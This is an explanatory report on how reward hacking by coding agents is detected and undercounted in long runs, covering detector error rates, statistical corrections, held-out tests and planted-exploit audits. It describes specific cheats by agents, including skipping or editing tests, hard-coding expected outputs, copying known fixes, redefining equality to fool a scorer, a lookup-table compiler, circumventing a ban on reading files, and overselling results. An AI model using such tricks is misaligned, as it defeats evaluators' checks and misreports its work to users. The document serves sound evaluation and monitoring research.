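# Detection limits and the undercounting of reward hacking in long coding-agent trajectories

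## Cheating by coding agents and the length of their runs

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Companies train these agents, and evaluators score them, largely by running automated tests on the code they write. Some agents pass the tests in ways the task's designer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and "cheating" is the everyday word for it.

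Published cheating rates count only the runs in which a detection method found cheating. Missed cheating matters more as agents take on longer work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### How an agent works, and how tests grade it

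*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends this text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

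A trajectory is everything an agent does in one run, and the transcript is the written record of it. The main product is usually the edited code, and the closing message is the agent's account of its work. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (small units of text) it can process at once. When a conversation grows past a set size, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so an agent late in a long run may be working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

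In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes how it builds training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. The team takes a change that a GitHub project has already accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its broken state. The agent gets a description of the problem, and when it finishes, a script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team keeps a script only if it returns fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The pass-or-fail result is the agent's reward in training, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which also draws on real GitHub issues, use the same kind of result as the score.

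Test scripts are commonly used to grade coding agents because they are inexpensive and can be run at scale. But a script checks only the final state of the code, so a pass doesn't show how the agent got there. Many test suites also check too little. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that an incorrect solution could pass on 28.5% of them.

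### What reward hacking looks like

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the task-setter did not intend. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman trace the problem to the gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented. The term "reward" strictly applies only to training, since an agent under evaluation receives none. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* treats cheating during evaluation as a habit the model learned in training.

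The crudest way for an agent to cheat is to edit a test. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts it as cheating when an agent marks one of the project's existing tests as "skip" or "expected to fail". An agent can also hard-code the answers without changing the tests. In one pattern that *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes, the agent opens the file of test cases, finds the exact inputs and expected outputs, and writes code that returns those outputs without computing them.

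An agent can also copy a known fix. Benchmark tasks often come from bugs that developers repaired years ago, and the repair may still be in the project's version history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by the coding-tool company Cursor of its own and other models. In one example, Cursor's Composer 2.5 found the later commit that fixed the bug, read it and applied it with a single command. The resulting code is correct, so testing it cannot reveal the copying. Finally, an agent can attack the scoring code, as when OpenAI's o3 redefined the equality operator so that METR's scorer would treat every answer as correct.

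The Qwen Team ran an automated review of one model's runs during training and found the agent mining the repository's history in 21% of them, fitting its code to the visible tests in 30%, tampering with the evaluation harness in 8% and tampering with the tests in 4%. Not all of these suspicious behaviours are confirmed cheats. They also did not help on average, because the team had already removed later commits from the histories. The model solved 60% of tasks overall, but only 41% in runs where it tampered with the harness. The rate of attempted cheating can therefore differ considerably from the rate of successful cheating for the same model.

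### Where cheating ends

An agent that tries, fails the tests and stops has not cheated. An agent that passes with poor work is harder to classify, because its code can fall short in ways the tests don't cover without any trickery. METR (2025) estimated that agents' code changes that passed the human-written tests still needed 26 minutes of repair on average before a project could accept them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation company Scale AI, builds this distinction into its labels. It calls a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test, and reserves "violation" for unearned passes with evidence of a concrete exploit or misrepresentation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

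Overstated reports are a separate problem from cheating. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines "overselling" as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. In one of its borderline examples, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login the agent could not get past. The claim was probably true, since the agent had written the link and the deployment had succeeded, but nobody had verified it. *FrogNano* also records unverified claims of success, but does not reach a verdict of hacking on those claims alone. This separation seems right, because an agent may cheat and admit it, or work honestly and still overstate its results.

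Researchers disagree about how much the agent's intent should matter. Luo and colleagues generally require evidence of it. CAISI's *Background* sets the model's intent aside, arguing that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model understood. METR found cases that are difficult for both positions. On one task, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere in their environment and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking while conceding that it is odd to accuse someone of stealing answers that do not exist. On another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left this task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had learned a strategy or forgotten the rule. Forgetting is presumably more likely in a long run, so this ambiguity may grow with length.

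Whether looking things up counts as cheating is also contested. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* does not count merely reading the test files as hacking. Jain points out that searching the web and the project's history is ordinary engineering, and that some evaluations are meant to test this skill; searching becomes a problem when the score is supposed to show that the agent can fix the bug unaided.

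Disagreements between human reviewers limit how accurate we can say any detector is. When two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently sorted 39 trajectories into legitimate passes, unearned passes and reward hacking, they agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in all eight disagreements. A detector that matched one of them perfectly would have made eight errors by the other's standard. Evaluation results can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR's (2026) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

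### Four meanings of "long"

Studies of long runs use at least four measures of length, and a result on one does not automatically carry over to another.

**Transcript tokens** measure how much text someone checking a run for cheating has to read. They are easy to confuse with the tokens a run consumes, which most cost studies report. The harness sends the accumulated history back to the model at every step, so consumption grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about five million.

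**Steps** count the rounds of the loop. They usually rise along with tokens, but a step's output can range from a single line to an enormous log. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tools' output raised the bill by about 7%, because the agent took extra turns to diagnose and re-read what was missing.

**Human time** is how long a skilled person would need for the task. It is the basis of METR's "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this measures a task's difficulty and does not directly show how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write all at once what a person would write in pieces. For the longest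 tasks, the human time is often a guess. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of its longer tasks had no timed human attempt.

**Code size** is the number of lines in the program to be written. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking on large projects, measures it by the length of a reference solution, which ranges from roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand lines. Code size does not always reflect effort, since a one-line fix in a large codebase can take a person a day to find.

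The best evidence on how far these measures diverge comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and compared their token use with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a developer. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no association. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Token use could differ by as much as thirtyfold between two runs at the same task, though the longest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) held problem difficulty constant and still found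 large gaps in token use between programming languages, in part because agents kept producing code that would not compile in languages they handled less well.

Long tasks are usually harder too, which complicates every comparison between short and long runs. METR's method relies on AI success falling as tasks take humans longer. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A run can also be long because the agent is failing. Bai and colleagues found that models used more tokens on the tasks that all eight failed than on those that all eight solved, and suspect that models cannot tell when a task is beyond them and so keep retrying. A stuck agent has more reason to cheat, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*,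 a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. A study that finds more cheating in longer runs may therefore have found the effect of difficulty. A fair test of detection has to vary the length while keeping the task and the cheat the same.

### Detectors and what they miss

A detector is any method that labels a run as cheating or clean. A test audit checks the agent's product or its environment without relying on the transcript, for instance with held-out tests that the agent never had access to. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a run and decides whether it contains cheating; CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes judges that work from a rubric of known cheating risks for each benchmark. Chain-of-thought monitoring searches the reasoning that a model writes before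 it acts for signs that it plans to cheat. (A monitor is a detector that runs during training or deployment.)

A detector's sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of cheating runs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. If a detector flags 80 of 100 cheating runs, its sensitivity is 80% and it misses the other 20. If it also flags 9 of 900 clean runs, its false-positive rate is 1%.

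Sensitivity could fall or rise as runs get longer. Copying a fix can take one command, and a judge may well miss one command in 100,000 tokens. But an agent that cheats repeatedly over a long run gives a detector more chances, and catching it once is enough to flag the run. Whether the share of undetected cheating rises with length, and for which of the four kinds, needs to be tested empirically.

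## How missed cases and false alarms distort a measured rate

The measured rate of cheating is the share of runs that a detector flags. Missed cases lower it and false alarms raise it, so whether it is too low or too high depends on which are more numerous. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment that researchers now apply to LLM judges.

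### From the measured rate to the true rate

Let h be the true rate of cheating, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Cheating runs make up a share h of all runs, and the detector flags a share s of them, which adds s·h to the measured rate. Clean runs make up the remaining 1 − h, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of them, which adds f·(1 − h). The measured rate m is the sum:

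m = s·h + f·(1 − h)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this formula and solve it for the true rate. The right-hand side equals f + (s − f)·h, so subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

h = (m − f) / (s − f)

The measured rate is too low exactly when the detector misses more runs than it wrongly flags, that is, when (1 − s)·h is greater than f·(1 − h). The errors cancel at a break-even point of h = f / (f + 1 − s), which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The detector undercounts above that rate and overcounts below it, where there are few cheating runs to miss and many clean runs to flag by mistake. With a 1% false-positive rate, the break-even point is a true rate of about 17% at 95% sensitivity and about 2% at 50% sensitivity.

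An invented example, with 10,000 runs in each column, shows how this can distort a comparison between short and long runs.

| | Short runs | Long runs | Long runs, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Cheating runs flagged | 475 of 500 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Clean runs flagged | 95 of 9,500 | 80 of 8,000 | 1,200 of 8,000 |
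| Measured rate | 5.7% | 10.8% | 22% |

Cheating is four times as common in the long runs, but the measured rate less than doubles, from 5.7% to 10.8%. Any trend fitted to the measured rates would have the same error. If sensitivity on long runs were only 20%, the measured rate would be 4.8%, and cheating would seem to become rarer as runs got longer.

The last column has the opposite error. A false-positive rate of 15% pushes the measured rate to 22%, slightly above the truth, although the detector still misses half of the cheating and more than half of the runs it flags are clean. A measured rate can therefore be nearly right even when the detector is poor. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an LLM judge checked whether recommended items appeared in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, which partly cancelled,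 so the 24 errors moved the measured rate by only four percentage points.

### What the correction needs

For the long runs in the middle column, the correction gives (10.8 − 1) / (50 − 1), which is 20%, the true rate. That calculation uses error rates for long runs. An evaluator who had measured sensitivity only on short runs would use 95 instead of 50 and get about 10.4%, which is no better than the uncorrected 10.8%.

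Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when true cases become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the error rates differ, by having LLM judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the gap between s and f was much wider for one model's answers than for the other's (0.53 against 0.18 with one of the judges). A correction that used one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident but wrong ranking. The same mistake could happen when comparing short and long runs, so an evaluator needs labelled examples of each.

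The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by s − f. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study tested positive for HIV, a measured rate of 5.3%. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with rates from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from one false alarm among 32 people without HIV.

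When cheating is rare, a small error in the detector's assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated rate of cheating. If the detector for short runs had a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 1%, a measured rate of 5.7% would correspond to a true rate of 2.9% instead of 5%. Checking 100 clean runs by hand would not reliably distinguish the two false-positive rates, since a 1% rate would produce one false alarm on average and a 3% rate would produce three.

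The correction can produce impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that three of its four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero, because one of the judge's error rates for that catalogue was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects the output of a GPT-5.4 classifier, replaces negative results with zero. It also acknowledges that it must assume the error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs of items hold across all 65,704 pairs.

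A measured rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When m = 0, the corrected rate can never be above zero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero rate places no limit on the true rate without independent data. This is true when sensitivity is unknown or close to zero, but not in general. If a detector reliably catches half of all cheating runs, then zero flags in 100 runs make a true rate above about 6% unlikely.

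Zhang and colleagues calculate that a measured rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56% if the check's sensitivity is around 20%. They present this as an illustration because they assumed the false-positive rate, and because their sensitivity figure is based on recurring defect patterns rather than individual conversations.

### Two opposed effects of length

Length may change both error rates. A judge might read a long transcript in 100 pieces and flag the run if it flags any piece. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of clean pieces and its errors are independent, the chance that a clean run produces no false alarm is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the judge flags about 39% of clean runs. Real errors probably cluster, because an unusual but innocent test setup could trigger the same mistake in many pieces, and clustering lowers the share of clean runs flagged. In the extreme case where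 a false alarm on one piece always came with false alarms on all the others, the judge would flag only 0.5% of clean runs.

If errors are independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for whole runs to 1% requires a rate of about 0.01% per piece, fifty times lower than before. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a piece can achieve this, but the judge will then miss more cheating. How much more depends on how well it separates pieces with cheating from clean ones. Suppose the judge gives each piece a suspicion score, and the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with pieces with cheating scoring three standard deviations higher on average. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms from 0.5% of clean pieces to 0.01% then lowers the share of pieces with cheating that the judge catches from 66% to 24%.

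Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) address a closely related problem in *E-valuator*. A model scores an agent's work after every step and raises an alarm if the run seems headed for a wrong answer, so more steps mean more chances of a false alarm. They take runs that ended correctly, record the highest alarm score each one reached at any step, and set the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. The same method would work for detecting cheating, with clean runs in place of correct ones, and it does not require errors on different pieces of a run to be independent.

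By the formula in Sadhuka and colleagues, an evaluator who sets a detection threshold on clean runs needs at least 299 of them to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The clean runs must also resemble the runs under test. A threshold set on short runs would probably be too low for long ones, which have more steps at which to reach a high score.

Long runs can also make cheating easier to catch. Suppose a judge has an independent 20% chance of noticing each trace of a hack. It catches 20% of hacks that leave one trace, but 89% of hacks that leave ten, because it misses all ten only 11% of the time. A copied fix may leave a single trace, while an agent that builds its solution around the expected test outputs may leave many by returning to them repeatedly.

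This calculation also assumes independence, which here overstates how many hacks the judge catches. A judge that does not recognise a technique may miss its tenth trace as easily as its first. Suppose it detects 40% of the traces left by half of all techniques and none of those left by the rest. The average chance of detection per trace is still 20%, but ten traces per hack raise the share of hacks caught to only about 50%.

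Together, the two effects can also make detection seem to improve with length if only sensitivity is considered. Suppose the 100-piece transcript contains a hack with a single trace, and the false-alarm rate is again 0.5% per piece. The judge now flags 51% of cheating runs, up from 20% when it read only the piece with the trace. Most of that increase comes from false alarms on pieces without the trace. The judge also flags 39% of clean runs, so the gap between s and f shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 12.

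### Estimating the cheating that no detector found

The correction requires the detector's sensitivity, which is hard to measure without knowing how much cheating it missed. Comparing two detectors may get around this problem. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 cases of cheating among the first detector's flags and 50 among the second's, with 25 cases on both lists. The second detector caught 25 of the first's 40 cases, or 62.5%. If it also caught 62.5% of all cases, then its 50 cases imply a total of 80. Together the detectors found 65 cases, so both missed the remaining 15. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80.

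Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind the two-list version: the population does not change between counts, nobody misidentifies a member, the lists are independent, and every member is equally likely to be found. Two detectors that label the same finished runs meet the first assumption, but the other three are doubtful.

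Misidentification makes the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in genetic surveys create "ghost" animals, which add to the count but are never detected again. False alarms have the same effect unless both detectors raise them on the same runs. If ten false cases remained on each list and the lists shared none of them, the estimate would be 50 × 60 / 25 = 120 instead of 80.

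The estimate is too low when neither detector can recognise some kinds of cheating. If the runs also contained 40 such cases, the true total would be 120, but the two lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 80. It covers only the cheating that each detector had some chance of catching.

The bias appears even if both detectors catch some cases of each kind. For example, two detectors might each catch 80% of 100 blatant cases and 10% of 100 subtle ones, independently within each group. Each detector then finds 90 cases, 65 of which the other also finds, and the estimate is about 125 although the true total is 200. Blatant cases make up nearly all of the overlap, so both detectors look more sensitive than they are. An evaluator who used that inflated sensitivity in the correction would still undercount.

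The estimate will also be too high if one detector specialises in edited tests and the other in copied fixes, because they will rarely flag the same cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease-counting studies, strongly recommends at least three sources, because two lists are not enough to show whether they depend on each other.

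Adding more LLM judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates logically to another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimates that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. The study did not test cheating detection, but there is little reason to expect judges' errors to be independent in that task.

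To study cheating, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026, *BAITBENCH*) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had two LLM judges label 1,258 runs. One judge flagged 689 runs and the other 747, with 681 flagged by both. If every flag is a true case, the overlap formula gives a total of 756 cases. At least one judge flagged 755 runs, so together the judges would seem to have missed only one case.

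That conclusion would be unsafe, because both judges worked from the same evidence and the same instructions. For instance, they were instructed not to count an agent as cheating if it read the test answers while exploring but did not exploit them in its submitted solution. An evaluator with a stricter definition could not identify those cases from the judges' agreement.

Two detectors work better together if they fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between records to estimate how many actions agents had taken when their logs were incomplete. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a record of the environment's final state, which did not depend on the logs, raised this to 269.

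For cheating, the closest equivalent is to pair an LLM judge that reads the transcript with held-out tests that check the finished code. Even these may both miss the same cases, such as a correct fix copied from the project's history. Theodoro's simulations suggest that a modest dependence of this sort can make the interval very unreliable. When the logs lost actions that were undetectable from the final state 1.2 times as often as other actions, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, and the output showed no sign of a problem.

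## Audits that use hidden tests and planted exploits

An evaluator can run held-out tests on the finished code, or plant an exploit in the agent's environment and record whether the agent uses it. Neither method relies on the transcript, so accuracy need not fall as the transcript grows longer. Both methods can miss some reward hacking, and a failed held-out test does not prove that it occurred, because honest but poor work can fail too.

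### Held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI released in May 2026, asks agents to build whole programs. Its 30 tasks have reference solutions that range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check a single feature. After the agent finishes, the evaluators run held-out tests that combine those features. For a database, one visible test might check that a query can join two tables and another that it can group rows. A held-out test might require one query to join two tables, group the result and filter the groups.

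The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes all of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Weco's researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and several underlying models. Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out pass rates varied widely. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between the two grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body, the figure is 27 points and describes the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so the gap in a typical run may grow more slowly. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100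 points on tasks over 25,000.

### Does a gap show cheating?

The researchers call this difference the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification already says that people will use the features together. The reference solution passes both sets of tests, so the tests are achievable. On this view, an agent that passes only the visible tests has optimised its score at the expense of the specification.

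In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

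Most large gaps arose because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. The researchers found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. The database with the 65-point gap, for example, failed because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers say that this is not deliberate reward hacking.

Other results also suggest that much of the gap reflects poor engineering. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they found it harder to design a coherent program. The researchers also added combination tests to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test checked them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, probably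 because those combinations are just difficult to implement.

A compiler that nobody had optimised for these tests still passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check that the compiler rejects such programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected no invalid ones would therefore have a gap of about 20 points between its visible and held-out pass rates, without any cheating. These 61 tests also weaken the claim that the held-out tests only combine features that the visible tests cover.

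*OWE-Bench* (2026) provides better evidence that large gaps can occur without much cheating. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues at the company Mercor gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The best-scoring model used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, solutions scored 18 points higher on cases the agent had been given than on hidden ones. LLM reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding included in the count. They found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in only 38 runs, or 1.3%.

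The reviewers may have missed some attempts, and Cole and colleagues warn that finding none for a model does not prove there were none. But even if the reviewers caught only one in ten, about 13% of runs would contain an attempt. If each of those runs had the maximum gap of 100 points, they would account for only 13 of the 18 points. The models also seem to have underestimated the gap. When asked to predict scores from the log of each run, they predicted an average gap of 5.5 points. An agent that had knowingly fitted its solution to the given cases would have had reason to predict a larger gap.

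The low count of exploits depends on a strict definition. Cole and colleagues counted a run as an exploit only if the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work, and they recorded ambiguous cases separately. Some of the behaviour they describe as a failure to generalise is close to reward hacking. On a task to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs rather than the interpreter that runs them. The gap between practice and hidden-test scores would be the same whether this was a shortcut or a misjudgement.

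Held-out tests therefore work well for checking whether the code does its job, but a large gap cannot establish that a particular agent cheated. Bad code can also have a small gap. In *SpecBench*, compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests.

### Code size and the length of a run

The gap may grow with code size for reasons other than cheating. *SpecBench* averages 53 visible tests for tasks under 10,000 lines and 54 for tasks over 25,000, although the larger programs contain about nine times as much code. The visible tests therefore cover less of a large program, and an honest agent that relies on them will miss more bugs. Programming language also changes with size. Seven of the nine programs in the smallest group are in Python, while all of those in the largest group are in C or Go.

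Code size also does not show how long the agent's transcript was, or even how much code the agent wrote. The agent's lookup-table compiler, for example, had 2,900 lines, while the reference solution had about 50,000.

The number of search steps is a closer measure of run length. At each step, an agent revises the program for up to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers. The gap persisted with more steps, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew late in the search. The pattern also depended on how the software chose which version to develop further. When it developed a single line of versions and kept the best so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

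An appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study with a steeper trend. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers counted a task as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a full model. The share of such tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

This rise may overstate how much cheating increases with length. A task can count as reward hacking only if the agent has found a speed-up in isolation, and agents find more of these when they have more steps. The share of tasks counted as reward hacking would therefore rise even if the proportion of speed-ups that were not genuine stayed the same. An honest improvement can also fail the second test, since speeding up one kernel makes little difference to a model that spends most of its time on other operations.

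### Shortcuts that pass held-out tests

Held-out tests cannot detect a shortcut that produces correct code. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured how common such shortcuts can be on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages. They used a panel of three LLM judges to find runs in which the agent had retrieved or reconstructed an existing fix. With internet access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed the hidden tests in 89.6% of runs, and in 72.1% of all runs it passed with the help of a shortcut.

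Held-out tests are better at catching hard-coded answers. In *OWE-Bench*, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast paths for known MicroPython functions in seven runs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. But the tests may add little to a review of the transcript. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that made it easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files. Its held-out tests improved detection only minimally over an LLM judge, which worked very well in unambiguous cases. That result may not extend to long runs, where a judge has far more to read.

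### Planting an exploit

A planted exploit can reveal copying even when the copied code is correct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder called "admin" to each of 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The folder contains the task's reference solution and the tests that will grade the agent, as if left there by mistake. Monitoring software logs every access to these files, and the grading script checks the log after the agent finishes.

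Five models attempted every task once under each of five prompts. The first prompt was the unmodified task, and the other four each added one instruction, ranging from a general warning about vulnerabilities to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid any hacking vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read "admin" |
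|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific instructions reduced it much further. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because an evaluator can ask an agent not to cheat but cannot name a vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not respond to either of the vaguer warnings. Its rate was higher under the general warning than with no warning, but that increase could be due to chance because each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

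Some agents worked around the instructions. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution and test scripts, reasoning that the ban covered reading files but not running them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, under the general warning, justified copying the reference solution as a legitimate way to solve the task.

The log is reliable evidence that an agent accessed a file, but not that it cheated. Roth and colleagues say the folder's README indicates that agents should not explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the solution and test files are for. With no warning in the prompt, an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to look. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. A text search across all files in the working directory would presumably also trigger the alarm. Longer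 runs involve more exploration, so such false alarms could be more common in them.

The rate also depends on whether reading the tests counts as reward hacking. Agents accessed the planted files in 359 of 2,183 completed runs, or 16.4%. In 137 of these, they accessed the tests but not the solution. Counting only the runs in which agents accessed the solution gives a rate of 10.2%.

Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, because the log covers only the exploits they planted. Other exploits are common in the underlying benchmark. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that models prompted to look for exploits in an earlier version of Terminal Bench found at least one in 47 of the 89 tasks. But the rates are a lower bound only if every logged access counts as cheating. If some were innocent, these false alarms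 could outnumber the exploits that the log missed.

A model's cheating rate on one planted exploit does not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

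### When agents use a planted exploit

In the runs with the general warning, agents accessed the planted files more often on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues defined difficulty by how long models took to solve a task legitimately, so this result cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of run length.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, an earlier study that placed hidden solutions and exploitable bugs in text-based games. They varied the difficulty of three games while keeping the type of exploit the same, and for most models and games cheating rose steadily with difficulty. They made the sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling it more, which also lengthens an honest solution. But they made Wordle, a word-guessing game, harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game. If cheating also rose with difficulty in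 Wordle, longer runs cannot explain that increase.

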